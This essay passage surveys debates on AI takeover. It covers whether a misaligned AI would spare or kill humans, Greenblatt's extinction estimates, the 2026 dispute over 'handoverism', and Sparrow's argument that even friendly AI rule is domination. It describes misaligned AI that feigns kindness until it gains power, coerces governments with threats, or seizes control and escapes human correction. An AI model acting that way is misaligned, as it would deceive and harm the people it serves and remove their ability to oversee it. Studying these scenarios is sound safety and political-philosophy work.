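Christiano's main evidence is that humans have this slight kindness toward weaker creatures. He thinks people would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on such creatures, whereas he took Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Kindness this small takes almost no resources, so evolution and training would put little pressure on it to disappear. AI systems also learn from text written by people who are kind, and their training rewards them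 for at least seeming kind. This seemed to him as good a route to kindness as the one humans took.

Soares argued in *Niceness is unnatural* that human kindness depends on many details of how our minds work, and that a very different mind would differ in those details. Yudkowsky listed roughly ten of them, including our need to trade favours and our habit of understanding other people by empathy. Christiano used the list to argue the opposite. If ten separate things each push humans towards kindness, he reasoned, other minds will probably have some of them, or have others with the same effect. He thought a single rare cause would have been better evidence that humans are unusual.

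Soares then questioned whether humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He wrote that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. He argued that people who help the weak usually also want to improve them, and the weak might not like the result. Christiano answered that ordinary people notice when those they are helping hate the help, and try something else.

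Another participant said that he liked chickens and wished them well, but wouldn't mind a future without any. Kindness like his might spare living chickens but still let the species die out. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the exchange took place, doubted that an AI would stay kind once it became vastly more capable and thought hard about what it valued. It might decide, for instance, that the people alive now deserve no more concern than the better people it could create. One reply was that an AI that started with any kindness would foresee this change and steer its own development to avoid it.

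Neither Soares nor Christiano persuaded the other, but Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing people alive and warp them in some direction it preferred, rather than kill them. Christiano had never claimed that survivors would be well off. He thought it quite possible that an AI would have preferences about people that conflicted with their own, and he put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. By the end, much of their disagreement was about the condition in which people would survive, which also separates a tolerable form of managed coexistence from a terrible one.

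There is little evidence either way on whether an AI would be kind to humans. Humans are a single example, and nobody knows how far to generalise from it. Today's chatbots are mostly polite and helpful, which fits Christiano's view, but Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that acting nicely 95% of the time doesn't make an AI 95% nice. It might have many reasons for acting nicely that would no longer apply once it had the power to reshape the world.

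### Caring about people in the wrong way

Even if an AI devoted a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want", Yudkowsky and Soares think this would probably still go wrong, because the phrase can be read in so many ways. If the AI granted every wish, humanity would be destroyed as soon as someone wished for it. The AI might keep people apart so that they couldn't hurt one another, but let each of them ruin their own life. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

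Its other preferences would also interfere. Human conservationists might remove parasites from nature if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might also want to change some things about them. An AI with a sense of duty towards its creators is no safer, according to *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*. It could keep people alive against their will, or stop them from having children and make the last generation fairly comfortable while it took the rest of the universe.

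Yudkowsky and Soares offer these to illustrate how many ways an AI's values could differ from what people intended, and they expect the real outcome to be stranger. But a long list of bad readings shows that free and healthy people are unlikely only if the AI is about as likely to end up with any of those readings as with the ordinary one. An AI that learned about caring from billions of human sentences has had a lot of help in finding the ordinary reading. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI can know exactly what people mean by love for one's parents and still care about something that merely went along with it during training, just as people understand that sex evolved for reproduction and use contraception anyway.

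The argument for survival may establish that a misaligned AI would leave some people alive, but the less concern for humans the argument assumes, the less it can show about how those people would live.

### Before the AI is secure

Soares's second reason to expect extinction, which Bales also considers, is that people might build a rival AI. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI in control to kill everyone than to monitor them closely enough to prevent this, especially since they would try to evade the monitoring.

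A commenter replied that an AI could run several superintelligent guards for every living person. If the guards used as much power as the bodies they watched, the total for people and guards would be 1,600 gigawatts, double that for people alone but still a trivial part of the Sun's output. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the danger from humans to less than one in a billion using less than a trillionth of its resources. A secure AI could therefore act as a gatekeeper, like Tegmark's, and wouldn't need to kill anyone. The argument about rivals is much stronger in the first months or years, when the AI has few robots and people still have armies.

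Christiano considered this early period the most dangerous. A weak AI might threaten to kill people to make governments back down, and then carry out the threat. Or several AI systems might be fighting one another, so that even a short delay puts one at a serious disadvantage. Suppose two of them have equal industries that double in size every ten days, and one pauses for thirty days to protect the climate. Its rival doubles three times and becomes eight times as large, so the share of the total held by the AI that paused falls from a half to a ninth. The pause barely sets back AI systems as a group, but the one that paused may lose the war. Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doubted that there would be long fights over resources, because he expected one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly.

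A weak AI also still needs people's work, which is the best reason to keep them alive and the one Butler gave. It could need that work for a long time. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a journalist recalls visiting a company whose small robots delivered lunch on a university's pavements. The robots worked, needed no great breakthrough and seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later they still hadn't, although the company was much bigger. An AI that killed the people it depended on would destroy itself, though it might need far fewer than eight billion of them. Greenblatt adds that an AI may want human allies during this period, and mass killing would make them harder to recruit.

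The AI might also hesitate to kill people because it can't be certain that its victory is real. Christiano suggests that people, in worlds where they stay in charge, could simulate AI systems that wrongly believe they have won, and reward those that treat the defeated humans kindly. An AI that took this seriously might spare people in case it was in such a simulation. Soares regards some related theories of cooperation between parties that never meet as mumbo-jumbo. Christiano's idea also works only on an AI that cares about the reward.

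### Greenblatt's estimates

If misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, Greenblatt expects about half of the people then living to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, but the notes show how the parts of the argument fit together.

He starts with industrial expansion, which he thinks would kill everyone if the AI had no reason to prevent it:

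1. There is an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cares or because someone else would reward it for doing so.
2. There is a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough, for example because the AI is impatient or in a race. This leaves 0.85 × 0.80, or about 70%, in which people are safe from the expansion.
3. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the motive is large, over a thousandth of what the AI cares about. That lowers the 20% to about 15%, and the safe share rises to 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%.
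4. Some AI systems may not want to expand quickly at all. With that allowance, the chance that expansion kills a large part of humanity comes down to about 25%.

He then adds two other causes of death.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 30% of people on average | 15% |
| An AI that actively wants to kill or drastically alter people | An 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
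| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds about 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half.

Most of this depends on the 85% in the third step. A reader who liked the reasoning put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15%, and thought most of that came from the prospect of future trade with aliens. Using that figure instead raises the chance that expansion kills most people from about 28% to nearly 90%. Greenblatt and this reader can agree about what it would take to spare people and how dangerous the takeover would be, but their different views of the AI's motives lead them to disagree about almost everything that follows.

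The estimates also depend on who counts as dead. Greenblatt includes anyone the AI turns into an extremely different person without their informed consent, for example by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it. The inventor of Williamson's humanoids would probably count as dead after his surgery. People living in a shelter on a planet whose oceans the AI had boiled away would still count as alive.

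## Handing over control by choice

Greenblatt's estimates are about misaligned AI systems that seize power. Many people who expect AI to end up in charge picture a gentler process called handover, in which people deliberately transfer the direction of society to AI systems. "Handoverism" is the view that people should do this. Mostly critics use the word, and they also apply it to people who dislike handover but think it is unavoidable.

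A handover differs from a takeover in how the AI got its power, and from delegation in whether people can take that power back. Suppose seventy per cent of the second city's residents vote for the AI to run the city permanently, so the council hands over control by wiping the engineers' passwords and disbanding itself. It would have been a takeover if the AI had locked the engineers out before anyone voted, and delegation if the council had kept the passwords and could dismiss the AI next spring. The hospitals might run identically in all three cases.

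Neither boundary is sharp. Delegation can become permanent when the last people who could do the job retire, as in the pension example. *machine organizations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an "implicit handoff" inside an AI company, where staff rely on a model for more and more of their work in ways that outsiders can't follow. The post contrasts this with an unintentional takeover, in which a rogue model seizes the company against the wishes of many people there. In an implicit handoff, everyone is willing, but nobody decides to put the model in charge. Agreeing to delegate each task isn't the same as agreeing to hand over control of the company, so this is closer to gradual disempowerment than to a handover by consent.

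Handover also differs from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. The essayist Scott Alexander draws this distinction in "Against Against Handover", published in October 2026. According to Parekh's *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (2026), Alexander thinks almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism. Supporters of handover put human interests first, but believe that aligned AI systems in control might serve those interests best.

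### Whose consent would count

A handover is supposed to have people's consent, but it isn't obvious whose. An AI company's directors can agree to let a model run the company, but they can't consent on behalf of everyone whose life the model would affect. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects more broadly that nobody voted for the effort to build machines that can replace people, and he thinks people would vote against it if they could.

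*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly to set the pace of AI development. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. A similar assembly could consider whether to hand control to AI. Its decision would be good evidence of what ordinary people accept once they have heard the arguments, but its members couldn't consent on behalf of people who still disagreed.

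Democracies routinely overrule minorities, and the losers accept this partly because they may win the next election. A permanent handover of control removes that reason, so a majority that would be more than enough to pass a new tax may not be enough to approve a handover.

Later generations have a stronger complaint, because they have no vote at all. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that any constitution should expire after 19 years, because he calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults who had adopted it would be dead by then.

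A similar calculation works for handover. Suppose 60% of adults vote in favour, support is the same at every age, and each adult remains in the electorate for 60 years. One sixtieth of the electorate is then replaced every year. If nobody changes their mind, the share of living adults who voted yes after $t$ years is

$$0.6 \times \left(1 - \frac{t}{60}\right)$$

This falls to 50% after ten years, 30% after thirty and zero after sixty. If the AI cured ageing, the original voters would live on and might outnumber people born later, who had no say in the choice, for centuries.

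A supporter of a handover can point out that every generation inherits arrangements it never agreed to, including its borders and its constitution. But people have redrawn borders and replaced constitutions. A handover is unusual because nobody could later change or undo it. Refusing one also affects later generations, who might have had better medicine under an AI, but it normally leaves them free to choose differently.

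One compromise is a handover in which the AI holds a vote every 20 years and steps down if it loses. If it really would step down, people would still have the final say, and the arrangement would be a very long delegation. Whether people kept that say would depend on who counted the votes and whether anyone still knew how to run the city. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) opens with Madison's doubt, from the Federalist Papers, that "parchment barriers" are enough to hold back power.

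### Government as a service

Alexander treats government as a service that people want for what it provides, such as safe streets, honest courts and competent hospitals. Most people already leave governing to officials they have never met. If an aligned AI could do it better, people who care about their own interests would have a reason to let it govern.

Supporters often compare handing over control to adopting self-driving cars. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports their argument that people should drive much less, or not at all, once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. By the same logic, if AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases and preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical.

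The comparison with self-driving cars works well where people agree on what good performance is, and almost everyone wants fewer crashes. But a government also has to choose between a hospital and a school, or between this generation's pensions and the next one's debts, and no measure like the accident rate can settle those choices. The passenger in a self-driving car also still chooses the destination, and even an excellent safety record would not be a reason to let the car choose it.

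Customers can also switch service providers. The possibility of being replaced is much of what keeps plumbers honest, for example. The service argument is therefore strongest for delegation, where people can dismiss the AI. To justify a permanent handover, the argument must also claim that people can establish in advance that they will never need to dismiss it. Philosophers have argued for centuries over a separate objection, that even a perfectly kind ruler would wrong the people it ruled.

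### Alexander's five versions

Alexander describes five versions of handover: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. "Kemalist" refers to Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, and most likely to the army, which saw itself as the guardian of his secular republic and removed elected governments several times. Claude is Anthropic's AI model. The table's descriptions of the first four are based on the literal meaning of their names, and the details could differ a good deal between designs.

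| Version | What the AI decides | What people keep | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Whether an elected government has broken the founding principles | Elections, and ordinary politics within those principles | They can change governments, but not the principles or their guardian |
| President Claude | Whatever a head of government decides | The legislature, the courts and the constitution | Yes, as long as those bodies can remove it |
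| Parliament of Angels | Laws and policies, by agreement among many AI systems | Perhaps the choice of members | Only if they can replace the members or dissolve the parliament |
| Night Watchman | What counts as violence, and how to stop it | Almost every other decision | Probably not, since the force needed to remove it would look like a threat |
| God | Anything it likes | Whatever it chooses to leave them | Only if it lets them |

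In the city, a Kemalist AI would let residents close the hospital wing but might overrule them if they tried to abolish elections. President Claude could keep the wing open against their wishes, but they could vote the AI out in four years. Under the Parliament of Angels, several AI systems would have to agree, so residents might at least hear a debate. But if all the members were copies of one model, they would probably share its mistakes, and the debate would add little protection.

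An illustration in Parekh's post places the five on a slider that runs from human rule to God. The Night Watchman comes fourth, although it has the fewest responsibilities. This order makes more sense if the slider tracks how hard each arrangement is to undo, since the watchman stays in place while a president, who makes thousands of decisions, can lose office.

Alexander appears to favour the last version. Teslo quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose the direction for itself and humanity. They could simply prompt it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

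This is less reckless than it sounds, because it applies only to a fully aligned AI. Such an AI would take account of how much people value running their own affairs, and might let them continue to do so. But they would govern themselves only with the AI's permission, which it could withdraw. Full alignment is also a long way off, as is clear from the AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham, and Teslo doubts that anyone could ever verify an AI's benevolence. Someone could therefore accept Alexander's whole argument and still oppose handing control to any AI that exists today.

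#### The night watchman and *AI 2040*

In political theory, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. The research organisation Forethought has proposed a similar role for AI. Such an AI would stop people from creating a plague or staging a coup. The proposal is attractive because the AI might deal with the problems Bostrom thought only a singleton could solve, such as arms races, while leaving the rest of politics, such as setting bus fares, to people.

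The watchman needs great powers even though its task is small. It has to see into every garage to find the plague, and it has to be stronger than the general's army to stop him. An AI with those abilities could govern everything else as well, so only its own restraint keeps it in its role. A fixed term, like the one Goertzel gave his AI nanny, would help only if the watchman obeyed it.

Someone also has to define what the watchman prevents, as with Yudkowsky's Sysop. Libertarians did most to develop the idea of a minimal state, and some of them regard taxing the rich to support the poor as a violation of property rights. A watchman built on their definition would have to stop most governments from paying for welfare. One that prevented only physical attacks would leave the welfare state alone, but might also allow a company to buy up all the water. The watchman's designers would therefore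 settle a good part of politics when they wrote the definition, and voters could not revise it later.

Teslo complains that concrete accounts of how a handover would work are hard to find. She considers the most concrete to be *AI 2040*, a proposal by some of the most prominent members of the AI safety community. Such detail matters to the argument about consent because it lets a reader look for the last point at which people could still call off the handover, and for whose agreement they would need to go past it.

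### Three cases for keeping control

Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, rejects the belief that humans will inevitably hand over control to AI. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) is adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October and presents his own views, not the company's. The Harvard Crimson reported on the lecture in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). According to Ball, the industry has largely accepted that AI will exceed human abilities, become better suited to running companies and governments, and take them over. He said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

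Ball's evidence against inevitability comes from the job market. He argues that someone who held the consensus view five or ten years ago, if told what today's AI systems can do, would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is, and much more disempowerment generally. This is a reasonable point about speed, since the forecasters seem to have misjudged how quickly capable AI would displace workers. It is weaker evidence about where the process ends. In the model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise before they collapse, so both sides should expect a healthy job market early on.

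Ball concedes that he could be wrong. He said that if autonomous AI companies started to beat human-run ones, many of liberalism's basic principles might have to be abandoned. He wants people to use AI to expand their own abilities, and he thinks the industry has no positive vision of future institutions. His team was set up in August to work on one by asking how to restructure a free society while preserving individual rights and agency.

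Teslo objects to where the handover leads. Her essay *Handing over humanity* begins with an employee of a large AI company who told her that permanent rule by an AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he couldn't see where else humanity would go after superintelligence. He added that it was still much better than everyone dying. Teslo answers that even in the hopeful version, people are kept comfortable in a civilisation they don't direct. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity is supposed to have agreed to this arrangement. She also worries about ordinary life, since nobody has satisfactorily explained how people would still be useful to one another.

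Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, extends this worry well beyond government. He felt the same unease when he read Alexander's "God" proposal as when he sat through a talk whose slides Claude had obviously written, and when a friend who had never played a certain game competitively got Claude to set a new record in it within days. A night watchman wouldn't change any of this, and keeping the final say over public affairs wouldn't, by itself, give people much to do.

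Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is larger among people in core roles inside them. She had been in San Francisco for three weeks and based this on conversations, so the estimate is an informed impression. It also combines people who welcome a handover with people who are resigned to one but might support an alternative if they thought it would work. She has since told the New York Times that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they can't stop on their own.

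The computer scientist Boaz Barak tries to supply an alternative. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, summarises it, his argument runs as follows:

1. People use AI systems to monitor and control other AI systems, and so stay in charge of them.
2. The same methods help aligned systems to stay ahead of misaligned ones.
3. With that lead, the aligned systems keep the misaligned ones below the level at which they could endanger the world.

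Defenders can raise that level as well as keep attackers below it, because an AI that could overwhelm today's cyber defences might be harmless against better ones. But the plan depends on how fast defenders improve relative to attackers. Suppose defenders start with four times the capability they need and double it every year, while attackers double theirs every six months. Defenders would have twice what they need after one year and no margin after two. Barak accepts that people would quickly lose control on the current path, so his plan needs a limit on the rate of progress. Mowshowitz notes that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

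### Whether the critics have a stable alternative

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, doesn't want a handover either. But he argues that every alternative he has seen is worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. He thinks most company leaders know that a handover is deeply unwanted but have nothing better to offer, so they talk about doing "something democratic" and hope that people, with help from wiser AI systems, will work out the rest later.

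The argument for instability goes back to an earlier post of his, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, which divides the problem into two phases. In the first, people have to align AI systems and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, they face a second phase, in which AI is better than humans in essentially every domain by a widening margin. People must then either somehow keep effective control or accept disempowerment and plan for it.

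Competition makes the second phase so hard. Suppose two countries each have an army of AI systems, and one requires an officer to approve every attack. If approval takes a minute and the other side's systems act in a second, the careful country must drop the rule or risk losing. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", whom Mowshowitz quotes, says something similar has been happening for decades. Organisations that embraced computing, whatever their original purpose, did better than those that held back, and they gave more and more of themselves over to it.

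This is a serious difficulty for Ball and Teslo, because rejecting an outcome doesn't show how to avoid it. It affects Barak less, since he has described a mechanism, although an incomplete one. But Mowshowitz is rather quick to conclude that, because nobody has found a stable arrangement, the only options are handover or no superintelligence. Countries have sometimes restrained a dangerous technology despite the advantage of cheating. Most have given up chemical weapons, for example, although those are much less useful than AI would be.

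His own exception faces the same pressure. A country gains little by stopping short of superintelligence if another doesn't, so the ban needs nearly every country to join and some way to catch those that cheat. Enforcing it may be easier than controlling a superintelligence, because inspectors can look for large data centres and don't have to outwit a mind cleverer than their own. But the ban would have to last, and better methods might eventually let people build the forbidden system with much less equipment. The strictest enforcement would also start to resemble a gatekeeper, with governments in the role of the AI.

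Parekh also answers that people should expect billions of AI systems working for eight billion people, rather than one or two in charge of everything. That would rule out the God version, but it wouldn't address the competition between the people using those systems, which caused the trouble in the example of the two armies.

### The company dispute of November 2026

By mid-November the word "handoverism" had spread beyond specialists. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, told his followers on 16 November that everyone thinking about AI should learn it. Executives at two of Anthropic's rivals spoke against the idea that month, without naming Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI.

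On 25 November the news site Axios published Mills's report. According to the report, the view that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems was common inside Anthropic. People familiar with internal discussions said some employees had come to agree that superintelligent systems would end up with authority over humanity, and that people should often give it to them willingly, provided the transfer was safe. The report doesn't specify how many employees agreed. A company spokesperson replied that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

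Mills also collected statements from Amodei himself:

- In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and order humans around, as professors now direct their students.
- In an essay the same year, "Machines of Loving Grace", he imagined one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on the basis of human values.
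- In February 2026 he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI.
- That month he also said democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.

He had also said that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Under the strongest version of the service argument, there would be no such cases.

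The most striking item in the report was a slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces it to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. The phrase is ambiguous because "in a box" suggests that humans control the system, while "ruled by" suggests that they don't.

Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes his reply that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, explains that Amodei opposes giving AI the job of governing but has mixed views about automating particular tasks. He said that letting AI drive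 a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish is clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives. He added that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to protect jobs and to limit its ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. The accusation has some merit, since OpenAI and Meta are also trying to build very capable AI, and praising human agency doesn't explain how people would keep it. But everyone involved had a commercial interest. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares had just fallen below their opening price.

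The argument was partly about words, because surrendering free will is different from surrendering government. The resident who runs a bakery under the kindly AI still has free will, even though the AI governs. Mowshowitz called the report's framing uncharitable at best, because anyone who asks an AI to write a program gives it some decision-making power. Amodei's distinction between governing and automating is more useful. It correctly classifies easy cases such as a self-driving car, which automates a task, and an AI with the final say over the police, which would be a government.

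His own examples are harder to classify. One of a government's main jobs is deciding how to divide an economy's output, so the AI systems that do this in his essay's imagined economy would be at least partly governing, unless people could overrule them. And even if each automated task is harmless by itself, together they could leave ministers signing laws they can't assess, as Kulveit and colleagues warned.

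Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, rejects the denial. He considers support for handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and says that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. According to Parekh, co-founder Tom Brown said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". Amodei once named Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent AI "Minds" look after people who live in plenty, as the closest picture of a good future. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's reply didn't address his earlier remarks.

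In November, Williams had already accused effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has many members in AI safety, of being too open to handing the future to AI (*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, 2026). Mowshowitz, who opposes handover, checked Amodei's denial against his other public statements and found it consistent with them, though the 2023 slide came closest to being an exception. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also rejected what Ball calls the silent consensus. The record shows that Amodei wants AI to take over a great many decisions and has repeatedly said that people should govern it, but it doesn't show that he privately wants a permanent handover. His denial also can't guarantee that his company won't help bring one about through the automation he supports.

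Williams also says that handover is extremely unpopular with the public. This is plausible, and Castro mentions recent polls that found substantial concern about AI and its data centres. But that concern doesn't show what people think about who should govern. Their views would probably depend on the kind of handover proposed. They might answer very differently if asked about an AI president that voters could remove after four years than if asked about an AI that would arrange the world as it saw fit.

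## Whether kind rule by an AI would still be a loss of freedom

Voters could dismiss an AI president that governed badly. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks people aren't free without that power, even if their ruler never governs badly. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), he grants for the sake of argument that researchers might build a superintelligence that cares about people and treats them well. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research: if computers got control, people would survive at their sufferance, and "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Most writers who quote Minsky worry that people might not be lucky, but Sparrow objects to people being kept as pets at all.

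### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow takes his account of freedom from Philip Pettit, who defends a "republican" tradition that goes back to ancient Rome. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, Pettit said that for the Romans, being free meant having no "boss". On his account, someone dominates you to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in choices you are in a position to make, even if they never do. Their power is arbitrary if nothing forces them to take account of your interests as you see them. A slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes still acts by permission, which the master can withdraw at any time.

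*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) gives the example of nineteenth-century marriage in Britain and America. A woman with a gentle husband was better off than one with a cruel husband, but law and custom gave both men much the same power over their wives, so both women were dominated.

Sparrow's argument has four premises:

1. People should want to be free.
2. Being free requires that nobody can interfere in your choices at will.
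3. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices at will, because it could defeat any attempt to stop it.
4. Its kindness would affect how it used this power but wouldn't take the power away.

He concludes that people would be unfree under even the friendliest superintelligence, which gives them a strong reason not to build one.

The comparison with pets illustrates the fourth premise. A dog with a kind owner may roam the house freely and eat better than a stray, but the owner decides when it goes out and whether it has puppies, and the dog can't demand a justification. Sparrow expects people in the dog's position to work to please the AI, as dogs do with whoever feeds them. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, however, has said that people would want to be the family pet and "be taken care of all the time".

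Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, uses an analogy with air travel to explain why it matters who is right. People board planes because the best case is a safe arrival. If the best case were a hijacking that everyone survived, people could decide to stay at home without knowing the odds of a crash.

Bales discusses two tests for legitimate power that depend on whether people benefit, and a sincerely caring AI could pass both. But it would fail Pettit's test, which requires that the people under a power control it.

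### An AI that can't want to interfere

Some researchers hope to guarantee that an AI will never want to harm people and never want to change that about itself. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. But he argues that people would be free only if the AI *could not* act against their interests. This AI still could if it wanted to, so people would remain subject to its will.

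According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit thinks that normally only outside checks reduce domination, and that an inner obstacle counts only if it disables the dominator as a deep-seated neurosis would. A master whose conscience makes him reluctant to use the whip still dominates his slaves, but one with a phobia so severe that he can't pick it up may not.

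Sparrow doubts that a machine with such limits on its desires would be an agent. Luck makes the good point in reply that most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and we are still agents. Sparrow's other doubts are more serious. Nobody knows how to impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and a fixed idea of people's interests could come to differ from their own idea of them.

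Suppose engineers make the second city's AI incapable of acting against the residents' health. It can't poison the reservoir, but it can still close the bakery because cakes are unhealthy. To free the residents, the engineers would have to make the AI incapable of overruling the residents' decisions. The residents would then have the final say, and the city would no longer be a case of managed coexistence.

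### Who else would count as a master?

If being able to interfere with people is enough to dominate them, domination may be so common that domination by an AI would be nothing unusual. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination".

A storm can shut a bakery, but it doesn't dominate the baker, because domination is a relation between agents. A superintelligence could dominate people, since it has goals and could choose differently, but the requirement for an agent limits how far Sparrow's argument applies to gradual disempowerment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouse workers whose hours an algorithm can cut and who cannot contest its decisions. Some theorists hold that systems and markets can dominate people, but Pettit holds that only agents can. If he is right, gradually disempowered people might have as little say as the residents of the second city without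 being dominated.

The baker's neighbour might be gentle but easily strong enough to hurt her. Republicans can reply that he doesn't dominate her, because the police would arrest him if he hurt her, so he couldn't do it with impunity. The same reply applies to most strong people, but not to a superintelligent AI, since nobody could arrest it.

Pettit accepts that even caring parents would dominate their children if no law limited what they could do. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some of this power because children couldn't get adequate care and intimacy without it, but only as much as good child-rearing needs. Domination is therefore sometimes acceptable, contrary to what a strict reading of Sparrow would suggest. But children can't yet run their own lives, and Luck doesn't claim that adults are like them in this respect.

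He also puts God in place of the AI. God could interfere in anyone's choices and nobody could overthrow him, so anyone who accepts Sparrow's premises should apparently hope that God doesn't exist. People who hope that God does exist must give up a premise. This won't trouble readers who dislike the idea of a divine ruler, but it shows that Sparrow's reasoning doesn't depend on any flaw in the AI and would apply equally to a perfect one.

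Governments also interfere with people, by taxing and imprisoning them. Lovett and Pettit argue that a state needn't dominate its citizens if they control it together through debate and elections, and through the prospect of resistance if the government ignores these. Critics reply that a single voter among millions has almost no control. If the critics are right, ordinary citizens already have a master, and AI rule would replace it with another.

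AI rule might even free many people from domination by others, since a capable AI could protect workers from vindictive employers and wives from violent husbands. Pettit once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he described. Because domination comes in degrees, a republican has to weigh thousands of small dominations against one enormous one. The best republican answer is that people under the small ones have somewhere to turn, such as a court or a different employer, while people ruled by an AI could appeal only to the AI.

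### Freedom as being left alone

Premise 2 competes with a well-known view of freedom that Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, which holds that you are free if nobody actually prevents you from doing what you want. Sparrow suspects that this view's influence on modern culture explains why far more people worry about whether AI will be friendly than about its power.

Goldwater, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, discusses a more careful version from Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who think unfreedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, a kind master's slave is probably unfree because masters often change their minds, though masters might not have been that way.

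A simple formula brings out the disagreement. Let $w$ be the chance that a ruler wants to interfere in some choice of the baker's, and $s$ the chance that she could stop it if it did. The chance that she makes her choice undisturbed is

$$1 - w(1 - s)$$

If an elected council wants to interfere half the time, but the baker can stop it nine times out of ten through the courts or the next election, she gets her way 95% of the time. If the AI wants to interfere only once in a thousand times, but she can never stop it, she gets her way 99.9% of the time. She is therefore freer under the AI if freedom depends only on how likely she is to get her way. Lovett and Pettit also want interference to be unlikely, but they want $s$, the chance that she could stop it, to be high however small $w$, the chance that the ruler wants to interfere, is. Since $s$ is 0.9 under the council and zero under the AI,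 she is freer under the council by their standard.

Carter and Kramer's view still gives the baker a reason to want control, because $w$ can change. If there is a 1% chance each year that the AI turns against the residents for good, the chance that it has done so within six years is nearly 6%, and her prospects are already worse than under the council. The two views disagree completely only if the AI is certain to stay kind.

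In that case Pettit's position is harder to defend. Some of his critics argue that a powerful person's character should count when judging whether they dominate others. The political theorist Ian Shapiro imagines a playground bully who could beat up any smaller child but is known to beat up only the black children. It seems wrong to say that he dominates the white children just as much.

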